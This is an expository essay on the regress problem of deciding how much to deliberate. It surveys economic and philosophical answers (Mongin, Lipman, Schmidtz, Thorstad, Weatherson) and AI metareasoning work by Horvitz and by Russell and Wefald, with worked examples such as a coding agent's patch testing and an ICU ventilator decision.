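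One could also object that people reason at only a few levels. Beyond some point they cannot define the methods they are choosing between, let alone the costs, so nobody can say whether the series converges. Mongin has several answers. One is that each stage might take so little time that infinitely many fit into a finite period. But an agent that needs the answer from the level above still can't begin, however quick the stages are. His better answer turns the objection against the person making it. If coherence matters, and nobody can determine whether optimisation is coherent, then nobody can determine whether it is rational.

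He then moves the problem from the agent to the economist. Suppose an economist claims that people optimise at three levels and no further. If they stop there, they may not be optimising at all, and the economist does not have a theory of optimisation. If they optimise at higher levels without being aware of it, the economist has to assume costs for those levels, and the regress returns. An economist who models only a decision and the effort spent on it could accept that such people are not full optimisers. That would be awkward for someone who believes that all rational behaviour is optimal, but not for someone who set out to describe limited agents.

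Finally, a defender can say that every principle of decision leads to a regress, so the regress is no argument against optimising in particular. Mongin answers with a routine that settles: an agent could optimise up to some level, and at every level above that adopt the constant rule that endorses the level below. He admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. This weakens the comparison, because a person who endorses whatever she is doing also passes the test, however foolish her behaviour. Coherence therefore isn't enough to make a principle rational. Mongin says he has an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and that it succeeds only if the burden of proof lies with those who defend optimisation.

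### A list of options that keeps growing

Lipman asks whether economists can describe a limited agent's situation so completely that it does no harm to assume the agent picks the best method of deciding. They would have to list everything the agent could do, including every way of thinking about what to do, and everything it is unsure of. For the bet on the 500-digit number, the construction goes as follows.

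1. The agent has two actions: take the $100, or bet that the number is not prime. Call this set of options D₀.
2. It is unsure which action is better, because it doesn't know whether the number is prime. The set of possibilities it considers is S₀. A function u₀ gives the value that each action seems to have in each of these possible states before the agent does any thinking.
3. A computation is a function that produces an output depending on the state, and a procedure is a plan for using computations. A procedure starts with either an action or a computation. If it starts with a computation, it specifies what to do after each possible output, which may be to act or to compute again. "Test whether the number is prime, then bet only if it isn't" is one example. The set of all procedures that the agent could build from computations about S₀ is D₁. It includes the original actions, because the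 agent can always act without computing.
4. The agent may be unsure about these procedures too. Perhaps it doesn't know how long the test will take or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. A new set of possibilities, S₁, represents this additional uncertainty, and u₁ extends the agent's impressions to the new options.
5. The agent can now consider ways of reducing that uncertainty as well, such as trying the calculator on another 500-digit number first. Adding these options gives D₂, which brings in further uncertainty, S₂, and so on.

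Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every available way to reduce the agent's uncertainty about those options. If S is all of that uncertainty and D(S) is the set of procedures an agent could build from computations about it, a fixed point is a set D for which D = D(S).

Fixed points are easy to find in two extreme cases. A perfectly rational agent has no uncertainty of this kind, so the list never grows beyond its actions. The list also doesn't grow if the agent cannot think at all. The difficult case is in between, where the agent is unsure and can reduce its uncertainty by thinking.

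The construction puts very few conditions on the agent's impressions, which may be badly wrong. The main condition is that adding options must not change how the existing ones look to the agent. The economist adds the options to complete the description, and the agent learns nothing from this. The condition would be strange if the agent had just learned of a new alternative, since that might well change her view of the old ones.

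### Why counting forever is not enough

In general, the list is still incomplete after infinitely many steps. Let D<sub>ω</sub> contain every procedure that appears at any finite level, and let S<sub>ω</sub> contain the uncertainty from all those levels. Each procedure in D<sub>ω</sub> came from some finite level, so S<sub>ω</sub> covers everything the agent might not know about it. But S<sub>ω</sub> generally also makes possible new procedures that are not in D<sub>ω</sub>.

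Suppose one computation can return any whole number n. A procedure could run it and then run a second computation that first becomes available at level n. This procedure acts after only two computations, but it belongs to no finite level because n has no upper bound. It isn't in D<sub>ω</sub>, so the list has to grow again. A similar problem arises for a procedure that never stops and runs one computation from each level in turn.

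Lipman identifies restrictions that would prevent this. The ordinary infinite sequence reaches a fixed point if each computation has finitely many possible outputs, the number of steps in a procedure is limited, and there is a finite limit on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The limit on steps is reasonable for an agent that has a deadline and needs some minimum time for each computation. A physical computer working to a deadline plausibly satisfies the other two conditions, so what follows matters mainly for agents without a fixed deadline. Lipman wants to include these agents because many problems have no obvious maximum number of computations, and there is usually time for one more.

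He numbers the levels with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers, so that the construction can continue past the finite levels. The first ordinal after all the counting numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. Ordinals such as ω and ω + ω are limit ordinals, because they have no immediate predecessor. At a limit ordinal, the construction collects everything from the levels below, then continues as before with new procedures and new uncertainty about them.

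Going only as far as ω + ω does not solve the problem, because a procedure can use the same trick there by obtaining a number n and then asking a question from level ω + n. The trick works because the list ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on climbs to ω + ω. The cofinality of a limit ordinal is the length of the shortest list of smaller ordinals that climbs to it in this way. Both ω and ω + ω have cofinality ω, the length of an ordinary infinite list.

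Some ordinals are out of reach of any such list. The smallest is ω₁, the first ordinal with more ordinals below it than there are whole numbers. For any ordinary infinite list of ordinals below ω₁, some ordinal below ω₁ is larger than all of them. The construction therefore no longer leaves out a procedure that draws on one question from each of infinitely many levels, because that procedure has already appeared at some level before ω₁.

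Lipman turns this into a general condition. A history is a record of the computations that a procedure has performed so far and the outputs they produced. The construction reaches a fixed point at a limit ordinal α exactly when the cofinality of α is greater than both of the following:

- the number of histories that any single procedure can generate;
- ξ, the maximum number of levels of uncertainty that a single computation can draw on.

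He then shows that if each computation has at most L possible outputs, a procedure can generate no more than 1 + L + L² + L³ + … histories. Ordinals can have arbitrarily large cofinality, so some α always satisfies the condition, even when L and ξ are infinite. For example, if every computation outputs 0 or 1 and ξ is finite, a procedure has at most countably many histories, and going as far as ω₁ is enough.

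### Why computations need a limit

Without a restriction such as the number ξ, there is no fixed point. Suppose the agent could compute any function of the state. Then for every set of states, it could ask whether the true state belongs to that set. A set always has more subsets than members, so there would be more possible questions than states. Each question gives the agent at least one procedure, and there would be too few states to represent everything the agent might not know about those procedures. Each time states were added to represent that uncertainty, there would be a still larger set of questions.

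The restriction is that each computation can use information from at most ξ of the levels. This is mild, since ξ can be an enormous infinite number. Lipman also considers a weaker restriction under which no single ordinal is far enough to reach a fixed point. The union of all the levels is then still a fixed point of a sort, but it may be too large to be a set, and he regards this version as more delicate.

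Economists had already handled a similar regress without going past the finite levels. In a model by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, players have beliefs about the world, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough there because probabilities at the finite levels determine the probabilities at the limit. But an agent's impressions of finite procedures may not determine its impression of an endless one. If a procedure asks one question from every level, the agent might like every version cut off after a finite number of steps and still dislike the endless version, or the reverse. Lipman sees no obvious reason to forbid this, so he uses the longer sequence.

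### What each series describes

Lipman found Mongin and Walliser's 1988 paper after finishing his own, and he remarked that its approach and conclusions were quite different. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of series. Mongin and Walliser's is a series of solutions that fails to settle. At each level, the agent solves its problem again with one more cost included, and the new solution can displace the old one. Lipman's series, which always settles, consists of descriptions of the problem, and each level adds options and uncertainty and removes nothing. He shows that the description is eventually complete without having to solve the problem at each level.

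The two models also treat the final choice differently. In Mongin's, no level includes its own cost, so there is always another cost to count. In Lipman's, the agent may dislike a procedure because its computations are costly, but picking the option that looks best has no cost. Lipman argues that an agent's choice must follow from what it perceives as best. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he notes that people explain even a lunatic's behaviour by how the situation looks to the lunatic. On this view, choosing the apparent best requires no further calculation and so adds no new level.

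In Lipman's approach, the options for the firm with two wages would include making 100 units, making 60, paying a programmer to work out which is better, and paying somebody to find out whether the programmer is worth the money. The manager would place some value on each option before anyone had done any work. If hiring the programmer looked best, the firm would do that. The manager might be wrong, but no new solution at the next level would overturn the choice.

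A natural objection is that no limited agent faces anything like the problem at the fixed point. The agent began with two actions and a number it couldn't factor, and it now has a list of procedures from infinitely many levels, perhaps more levels than there are whole numbers. An agent that struggles to decide whether a 500-digit number is prime can hardly form an opinion about each of these procedures.

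Lipman can reply that only the modeller uses the series, and the agent never goes through it. The agent needs only impressions, which can be very crude. For example, it might regard almost every procedure it has never considered as equally unattractive. Once a fixed point is known to exist, an economist can also work with it directly, without the long sequence of ordinals used to prove its existence.

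That reply answers the objection that it is inconsistent to model limited agents as choosing the best method, but it does not settle what such agents will do. The proof does not show how to construct the fixed point, and almost any behaviour is compatible with some set of impressions, so Lipman acknowledges that useful predictions require further assumptions. He later applied the approach to games and to contracts that do not cover every eventuality.

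He also leaves open where the impressions come from, which he calls an important and difficult problem. They may depend on details that the standard theory treats as irrelevant. For example, if a table lists a player's 45,000 strategies and the second is always better than the first, the player will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the player may well choose the first, even though only the order of the rows has changed.

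Even at the fixed point, thinking cannot remove all of an agent's doubts. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so an agent that wants to know whether a computation is worth running cannot find out by running it and has to rely on its impression. If thinking for another hour looks best, the agent will do so, whether or not the extra hour is worthwhile.

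## Ways to stop without another calculation

People and programs do stop thinking, usually after a step or two of the regress. Explaining why stopping is rational is harder, since any estimate of whether more thought is worthwhile adds another step. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for ways to end the regress without a calculation, such as a standard of what is good enough or a habit that has worked before.

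Thorstad sets three requirements for any solution. It should say which decision problem a limited agent faces, whether that is the base decision, the choice of how to think about it, or a higher-level choice. It should show that this problem usually has a rational answer, and explain how an agent with limited abilities could face such a problem at all. Thorstad doubts that Lipman's fixed point, which may lie beyond infinitely many levels, can meet the third requirement.

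### Settling for good enough

The philosopher Jon Elster argued in 1983 that an agent should simply decide, at some level, to stop deliberating and act. According to Thorstad, Elster thought the right way to do this was by satisficing, and that it would be fully rational. The idea is attractive because recognising a good enough stopping point takes less information than finding the best one.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains the difference with the example of buying a house. A buyer who wants the best result after search costs should stop when

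(chance of finding a better house) × (how much better it would be) < cost of looking further

To apply this rule, she has to estimate what else is on the market, whereas a satisficer only has to compare the house she is viewing with her standard. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. He bought the first house he looked at, which had 85%.

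With something as cheap as toothpaste, working out the best moment to stop searching can take more effort than it is worth, because it requires information about the chance of finding a better brand. Schmidtz grants that a shopper needs only a rough idea of when to stop, but points out that a shopper who accepts a rough stopping point is already satisficing about when to stop, if not about which brand to buy.

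The main objection is that somebody has to set the standard. If Rosenberg had insisted on 95%, he might have searched for a year. A satisficer also needs an order in which to examine the options and a way to revise the standard when the search goes badly. Thorstad observes that people often deliberate about all of these, and then the regress continues. Elster also cannot say that an agent who acts without deliberating is sure to do well enough.

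Schmidtz thinks standards come from a person's broader goals. A house buyer, for example, limits her search because she also has a job and a family. He advises a buyer who knows exactly what she wants to set a standard and take the first house that meets it, and a buyer with only a vague idea to set a time limit and take the best house she has seen by then. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house in the first five minutes may conclude that her standard was too low. But weighing goals against each other also takes time, and Schmidtz admits that a person can spend too long on it.

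A better reply is that an agent can set a standard once and use it many times. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions to reduce the burden of deciding case by case. Suppose the coding agent spends an hour, at the usual $2 a minute, working out how long to think about each patch, and then applies the answer to a thousand patches. The hour costs 12 cents per patch. If it moves the agent from its ten-minute habit to the best amount of thinking, it gains $4.60 per patch. This doesn't prove that an hour was the right amount of time, but the agent would have to be very wrong before the error mattered.

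Satisficing is also weak as a rule for choosing among options the agent has already found. Michael Slote imagined a woman who accepts a good enough price for her house when she could get a higher one with no extra delay or risk, and he thought this could be rational. Schmidtz disagrees. Suppose she receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment and prefers the larger one. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to choose the smaller one. On his view, satisficing makes sense as a way to end a search, but only because searching uses time and effort that she could put to better use elsewhere. The case for satisficing therefore still depends on the time and effort that deliberation takes, even if the satisficer never estimates them.

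Sometimes there is no best time to stop. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day. There is no best day to drink it, but any day is better than never. Schmidtz says that a sensible immortal would set an artificial deadline and drink the wine on, say, New Year's Eve. The immortal would have a good reason to pick some day, but no reason to prefer that day to the next.

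An agent in the regress could likewise argue that it had to stop somewhere. That is a good defence when it matters little where the agent stops. It would not excuse a coding agent for thinking only ten minutes about a patch that could permanently delete payment records, when an hour of thought would have been worth thousands of dollars more.

### Rules that survive

Leif Johansen remarked that people must eventually decide on intuitive grounds. Learning and selection offer one reason to trust intuition. People may follow a rule that nobody chose, because worse rules have disappeared. Suppose some software firms test each patch for ten minutes, some for a whole day and some not at all. If only those that test for ten minutes stay in business, the surviving firms use a fairly good rule, though none of them worked out how long to test.

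*The roots of rationality* identifies six processes that can lead agents to behave adaptively: thinking, learning, individual development, selection by markets, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. All except thinking can shape a stopping rule before a decision comes up, so they take no time from that decision. The regress can therefore end with a habit that the agent neither calculated nor chose.

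Conlisk warned that experience leads such a habit to the best amount of thinking only under delicate conditions. Suppose the coding agent in the worked example varies how long it thinks about its patches and gradually moves towards whichever length earns more. This works only if the agent handles many similar patches, learns how each one turned out, and can distinguish the effect of thinking time from luck.

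That last requirement is hard to meet. Suppose luck makes the profit on a single patch vary with a standard deviation of $50. Thinking for 16 minutes earns $18.50 more on average than thinking for 5. To detect this difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the agent must try about 60 patches at each length. The difference between 16 minutes and 10 is only $4.60, and detecting it takes about 950 patches at each length. An agent learning from experience therefore corrects large mistakes fairly quickly but small ones very slowly. Small mistakes cost little, so the slow correction would be harmless if the shop's code and customers stayed the same in the meantime.

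Learning by small adjustments can also mislead the agent. In the earlier example where thinking yields nothing until the thirtieth minute, an agent that starts at ten minutes and tries eight and twelve will find that eight loses less. It will then try six, and eventually stop thinking altogether, without discovering the benefit of thinking for thirty. The agent can also fail to learn about rare disasters. If one patch in ten thousand destroys the customer records, a bad habit can look excellent for thousands of patches.

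Selection among firms has similar limits. A rule that survives has done better than the alternatives it happened to compete with under past conditions, but a better rule may never have been tried. A careless firm can also survive for years by luck.

The regress can also return when an agent learns by trial and error. How much it experiments, and for how long, still has to be set somehow, and poor settings can lead to large losses. The agent may have inherited these settings too, so it doesn't have to deliberate about them, but then their quality depends on an earlier process with the same weaknesses.

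Some theorists conclude that researchers should use experiments to study how people handle the costs of deliberation. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, a book chapter on choices between nearly identical options, attributes this view to several writers, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economists Reinhard Selten and Mark Pingle. They accept that these costs are real but think the regress prevents anyone from building them consistently into a theory of optimisation. Experiments can show when people stop deliberating, but we still need a standard for judging whether they stopped at a sensible point.

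### When a good procedure leads to a bad act

Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." On this view, if satisficing is an appropriate way to choose, whatever the satisficer chooses is rational. Thorstad calls this approach indirection, because it assesses an act only through the thinking that produced it.

Simon's approach also offers a way out of Frank Knight's paradox that it is sometimes rational to be irrational. The remark comes from a footnote about a boy picking berries. The boy compares each further handful with the effort of gathering it, without drawing curves or estimating scales of utility, and Knight adds that the boy is quite right not to deliberate further. Weatherson suspects that by "rational" Knight meant "choosing as a perfect maximiser would". If so, the remark means that people who don't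 try to choose this way do better in the long run, which is surprising but not contradictory. On Simon's approach, the boy wasn't irrational, because he thought about the berries in an appropriate way.

Thorstad tests this approach on someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and includes a continental breakfast. This is a reasonable way to look for a room, but it has three blind spots:

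- It treats every price below the limit alike, so a room at $149 does as well as one at $100.
- It ignores anything she left off the list, such as a rewards programme.
- It doesn't let a strength make up for a weakness. She will refuse a room without breakfast even if the saving would buy the best breakfast in town.

Suppose she passes up an excellent $100 room with a first-rate rewards programme because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory room near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change her booking. A defender of Simon's approach has to say that the booking was still rational.

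Thorstad's other example is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but many intelligent people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Their answer seems to come from a shortcut that replaces "$1.00 more than" with "$1.00".

Psychologists have found signs that people notice when a shortcut is risky. People take longer over puzzles of this kind, and are less confident in their answers, than with versions that contain no tempting shortcut. Thorstad describes the decision to trust a shortcut as a balance between false positives and false negatives, in the terms of signal detection theory. Someone who overrides shortcuts more often will catch more bad ones but waste more effort on sound ones. Catching every bad shortcut would mean doing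 the long calculation every time, which would take too much effort. Good metareasoning will therefore let some mistakes through, and the wrong answers to these puzzles may be among them.

If so, an indirect theory implies that it is not irrational to believe that the ball costs 10 cents, or even to bet money on it. Thorstad finds this hard to accept. When someone points out their mistake, people may well say that they thought about the puzzle sensibly, but they don't defend the answer.

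Simon's defenders can reasonably reply that people also give up beliefs that were rational but turned out to be false. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home because of a good forecast and then gets soaked will wish she had brought it, but we wouldn't call her irrational. In Thorstad's case, though, the person already had all the information needed for the right answer and only failed to do the arithmetic. That difference matters if we are less willing to excuse a failure to calculate than a lack of information.

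### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own proposal is level separation, which judges an act, the deliberation behind it and the choice of that deliberation separately. Each is rational if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative at the same level. The effort of comparing hotels affects which search method is best, but it doesn't make one room better than another, so the guest booked irrationally even though the search was rational. The person who gave the wrong price for the ball reasoned badly, but may have been right to let that reasoning go ahead.

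This resolves the paradox in Knight's remark, because "rational" describes the procedure and "irrational" describes the act. It also explains why psychologists can call a rule of thumb sensible while saying that it violates the standards of good reasoning.

Applied to the regress, level separation answers Thorstad's three demands as follows. First, an agent faces a separate decision problem at each level where it has real options, which for people probably means only the first few levels. Second, each problem normally has its own rational answer. At the twelfth level, that answer may be to do nothing, because any deliberation there would take too much time and effort and be too unreliable. Third, people can deal with these problems without elaborate reasoning, because thinking produces feelings of confidence or doubt, and a person can decide whether to continue by responding to those feelings.

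On this view, it is no longer a problem if each level overturns the one below, as in the series Mongin described. The levels don't have to agree, so an agent doesn't need to follow them until they settle. Mongin would object that a principle of rationality ought to support its own use. Thorstad drops that requirement and can therefore say that a limited agent has something rational to do at every level it can reach.

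Judging deliberation and choice separately can be uncomfortable when a person's life is involved. Thorstad describes a mother so occupied with work, food and bills that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. He says she allocated her attention rationally, but the loan was irrational and her family can blame her for it. Many readers will hesitate to blame her, since people often excuse a bad choice made under that much pressure. Thorstad wants theorists to emphasize the quality of her deliberation at least as much as the quality of her choice. If society helps only those who are not at fault for their poverty, her claim to help may depend on whether it judges her deliberation or her choice.

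Savage's bet on a digit of pi raises a more technical problem. The bettor is right to guess, but under standard expected utility theory the guess itself is rational only if she picks the correct digit. She would then be rational only one time in ten, by luck.

Weatherson discusses a similar case. A person wins a prize for saying correctly whether a complicated logical formula is always true, and she can pay a small fee to have a computer check it. Under the standard theory, she should announce the right answer at once and save the fee. Weatherson thinks she should pay, and that someone who guesses correctly is lucky rather than rational. He therefore considers her limited computing ability when he judges the act, whereas Thorstad considers the effort of thinking only when he judges the procedure.

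### Whether the agent has to justify stopping

Under level separation, there is a best amount of metareasoning, but the view doesn't give an agent a way to find it. Thorstad intends this, because he is offering a standard for judging decisions rather than a method for making them. Whether a standard is enough depends on what a solution to the regress should do, and philosophers disagree even about what the problem is. Smith (1991) questions whether there is one in the title of his paper, *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?*

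In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Hanti Lin frames the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop. Lin compares it with a much older problem about belief. If every belief needs support from another, the chain of reasons seems endless. Some philosophers accept an endless chain, as long as nobody has to recite it. Foundationalists hold that the chain ends in beliefs that need no support from others, and coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as a group. On Lin's account, deliberation about how to decide must end after finitely many steps, and an agent is justified in stopping once deliberating further is no longer obviously better than one of the available acts.

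The agent only has to check that continuing isn't obviously better than stopping. It doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, or even estimate the value of continuing. Schmidtz proposes a similar minimum condition for rational choice, that the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for an option she gave up. A careless agent can easily meet such conditions. If the coding agent never notices that its patch could delete payment records, further checks will not seem obviously better than deployment, so it can stop checking and still meet the condition.

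Weatherson holds that the agent should follow the procedure that in fact solves what Conlisk writes as F(P), the base decision with the resources used in deliberation taken into account. The agent doesn't have to calculate that this procedure is best, or follow it for that reason. "The thinker just has to do the right thing", Weatherson writes. The regress never starts, because the agent can think the right amount without first solving the problem of how much to think.

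Weatherson gives the example of David, who is buying groceries that cost $5 each. David takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is leaking or badly dented, but he reads the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. He would lose the same $5 on any of them, so the stakes don't explain the difference in care. Weatherson's explanation is that a quick look often reveals cracked eggs, while almost nothing David could do in the shop would reveal a bad can. David never works this out, and Weatherson thinks he doesn't need to. He only has to shop as he would if he had spent an afternoon planning how carefully to check each item, and that planning wouldn't be worth his time.

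Weatherson still has to explain why he includes the cost of thinking once and not again at the next level. He rejects Conlisk's suggestion that the further problems are too convoluted to bother with, because a problem can be awkward to state and still have serious consequences. His own argument develops Conlisk's joke about economists from Mars, whose models give agents all the information they could want but limited ability to calculate. If a human economist proposed limiting the agents' information as well, the Martians could object that this starts a regress, since agents may also be unsure how much they know, and unsure about that too.

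Economists think an agent should do the best it can with the information it has, without first settling every doubt about that information. Weatherson says we should treat limited calculation the same way. The argument is effective against anyone who accepts expected utility theory but dismisses deliberation cost because of the regress. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how to stop, because an undecided agent can't follow the instruction to "do what is in fact best, given your limits".

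An agent could also have a good stopping rule by luck. Suppose two coding agents both think for sixteen minutes about each patch, one because of long experience and the other because somebody picked the number at random. If only results matter, the two are equally rational. Weatherson avoids this conclusion by requiring that the rule track the right answer "non-accidentally". Something must explain why it does, such as learning, selection or a competent designer, so his solution is only as reliable as the process that produced the rule.

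Another reply starts from the fact that an agent can't postpone its choice while it looks for a justification. Harris (2021) makes this point in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* about a related regress, in which a person is unsure which principle of choice is correct, unsure how to choose between principles, and so on. He argues that every decision is forced, because at each moment the person must either act or keep deliberating, and his slogan is "when forced, do your best". Since continuing to think is also a choice, an agent that demands a full justification for stopping should demand one for continuing too.

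Harris uses this approach to argue against the rule that people should reason as far up the series as they can. In the example, Baxter is walking to an important presentation, exactly on time, and sees a five-cent coin on the ground. Picking it up would take about two seconds, which works out at $90 an hour, but it would also be a distraction. Baxter may not know whether to take the coin, but clearly shouldn't miss the start of the presentation to think about it.

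The need for a justification depends partly on who has to use it. An agent in the middle of a decision has only its own view of the options, so we can't ask for much more than a condition like Lin's. The owner of the online shop can also compare the agent's stopping rule with others on thousands of past patches and keep whichever does best, even if the agent can't justify it. But she can learn little from past patches about an irreversible mistake that the agent has not yet had a chance to make.

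## How AI researchers put a value on a computation

AI researchers derived their stopping rules from expected utility theory. They treat each piece of thinking as an action that uses time and computing power and has an uncertain benefit. The agent chooses among these actions the same way it chooses among any others.

In 1952, I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and effort that reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which takes them into account. In 1968, the year of Matheson's paper on the value of analysis, Good proposed using this idea to control a chess program, which can't examine every line of play and has to choose which ones are worth examining. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman credit Good with both the distinction and the proposal in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989).

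*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives Type II rationality a stricter meaning: it describes agents that find the best way to choose their computations before they act. Such an agent would face the regress.

### A decision in intensive care

Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* divides the value of running a program into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best act available, given the results so far. The inference-related value is what the agent loses by computing those results, for example because a doctor has to wait for a recommendation. More computation is worthwhile if it raises the object-related value by more than the extra loss it causes. Horvitz concluded that when time is short, a rough approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis,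 in which case even a strict believer in expected utility should prefer the approximation.

Horvitz's group at Stanford developed this in the Protos project, and one of its test problems came from intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If the doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, they may have difficulty weaning her off it, and she risks pneumonia during a long hospital stay. If she needs the ventilator and doesn't get it, her heart may stop.

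The program has to work out p, the probability of respiratory failure, from her symptoms. Suppose that needless ventilation loses 20 units of utility and that failing to ventilate a patient who needs it loses 80. Ventilation is then the better choice if 80p > 20(1 − p), or p > 0.2.

Calculating p exactly is slow. The medical knowledge is represented as a network of 37 variables, and the method Horvitz and colleagues used splits the work into 144 smaller calculations. Each took about 12 seconds on a computer of the time, so all of them would take nearly half an hour. But the method also produces upper and lower limits on p as it runs. In a typical case, the gap between them halved every 36 seconds and was about 0.25 after 72 seconds.

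Suppose the limits on p at that point are 0.45 and 0.70. Both are above 0.2, so finishing the calculation would make p more precise without changing the treatment, and the program should recommend the ventilator at once. If the limits were 0.10 and 0.35 instead, p could still be above or below 0.2, and another 36 seconds of calculation might be worth the delay.

The expected value of computation is the expected utility of the best decision after computing for a further time t, including the harm done by the delay, minus the expected utility of the best decision now. The program should act once no value of t makes this difference positive. On sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the program could choose the treatment well before it finished calculating p. They also warned that calculating the value of computation can itself take significant time. They suggested studying each method's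 performance in advance, for instance while the computer is idle, and storing the results for use in an emergency.

### When a computation is worth nothing

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its standard form in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) and in a book published the same year. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the book's definitions. Let α be the act the agent would take if it stopped now, and α<sub>S</sub> the act it would take after a computation S. The benefit of S is the difference between them in utility, and its value is the benefit minus the cost of the time it takes:

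Δ(S) = U(α<sub>S</sub>) − U(α)

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

Here |S| is the duration of S and TC is the utility lost by taking that long. The agent doesn't know these utilities beforehand, so it uses their expected values. Ideally, it repeatedly does whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, then takes the act that looks best. This extends the economists' marginal condition to cover which computation to do as well as when to stop.

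Suppose the coding agent has written two patches and can deploy only one. It estimates that patch A is worth $50 and patch B $40, so it would now deploy A. A one-minute test of B, which costs $2, has a one-in-four chance of raising B's estimated value to $70 and otherwise lowers it to $30. If the estimate rises, the agent switches to B and gains $20. If it falls, the agent still deploys A and gains nothing. The test's expected benefit is ¼ × $20 = $5, so its value after subtracting the $2 cost is $3.

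If the test could instead move the estimate for B only to $45 or $35, the agent would still learn something about B, but it would deploy A either way. The benefit would be zero, and the agent would waste the $2 spent on the test. In both versions of the example, the expected estimate for B after the test is $40. A computation doesn't make an option look better or worse on average, so its whole benefit comes from the chance that it changes the agent's choice.

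For an option that isn't currently the best, the general formula is

E[Δ(S)] = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over x from α upwards

where α now stands for the value of the current best option and p(x) is the probability density of the other option's estimate after the computation. For the current best option it works the other way round. Testing patch A pays only if the result could bring A below $40, and good news about A has no value for this decision.

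A computation that can't change the choice by itself can still be useful in combination with others, so the exact value of a computation depends on what the agent might usefully compute afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines this value as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computation this involves. To calculate this value for the next step, the agent would have to work out all the later steps too.

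### What Russell and Wefald assumed

Russell and Wefald made the calculation manageable with several simplifications:

- The cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, and not on what the agent goes on to do.
- The agent compares single computations and never plans a series of them. They called this the meta-greedy approach.
- The agent values each computation as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. This is the single-step assumption.
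- Each computation changes only certain parts of the agent's picture, such as the estimated value of one move, and leaves the rest as it was.

The agent also needs to know how much each kind of computation tends to change its estimates, which it can learn by collecting statistics from earlier problems. The meta-greedy approach and the single-step assumption together give the one-step rule, under which the agent keeps thinking only if some single computation would improve its decision enough to justify the resources it uses.

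The regress remains in principle, because TC covers the time a computation takes but not the time the agent spends choosing it. Russell and Wefald's programs keep the choosing time short. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), first presented in 1990, describes a program for the board game Othello that does this in two ways. It looks up many of the probabilities in tables prepared beforehand, and it ignores any position that could not affect which move looks best, such as one reached by a reply the opponent would never choose because a stronger reply is available.

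Russell played the program against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that can't affect the result. Both used the same formula to evaluate positions. Against a search two moves deep, the program won 8 games out of 16 and examined about a fifth as many positions. Against a search six moves deep, it won 6 out of 8 and examined 76,371 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are too few to judge reliably which program was stronger, but a sixtyfold difference in positions is too large to be luck. But the count leaves out the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine, which is the time at issue in the regress.

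An earlier version had also beaten alpha-beta soundly. Russell and Wefald (1989) reported that result in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but in the same paper they called the single-step assumption "untenable in general".

Another of their programs, DTA*, searches for low-cost routes. *Application to Problem-Solving Search* (Prasangsit, 1999) explains how it chooses which routes to examine. Suppose the best first step seems to lead to a route of cost 10, and the second-best to one of cost 12. More searching can change the program's choice only if every route that starts with the best step and seems to cost less than 12 turns out to be worse than estimated. DTA* therefore starts with the route least likely to turn out worse. If that route's estimate holds up, the choice is confirmed and the program doesn't need to check the others.

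Russell and Wefald tried DTA* on the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding tiles, and on planning paths for robots. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) criticises DTA* because its estimates of utility cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory. This is a problem because the justification for DTA* comes from the same theory, but it doesn't show that DTA* searches badly.

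### Thinking as a Markov decision process

In the Markov decision process for deploying a patch, the states described the code and its test results. Hay and colleagues applied the same mathematics to thinking alone. In their version, a state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far, which determines what it believes. In each state the agent can run another computation, for a reward of −c, or stop. If it stops, its reward is the expected value of whichever option looks best by then. The total value of a way of thinking is therefore

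E[value of the chosen option] − c × E[number of computations]

Hay and colleagues used this form of metareasoning to prove a limit on how much the best policy computes, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every state. Its average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of one computation. If knowing the full truth would improve the decision by $10 and each computation costs $2, the best policy performs at most five computations on average.

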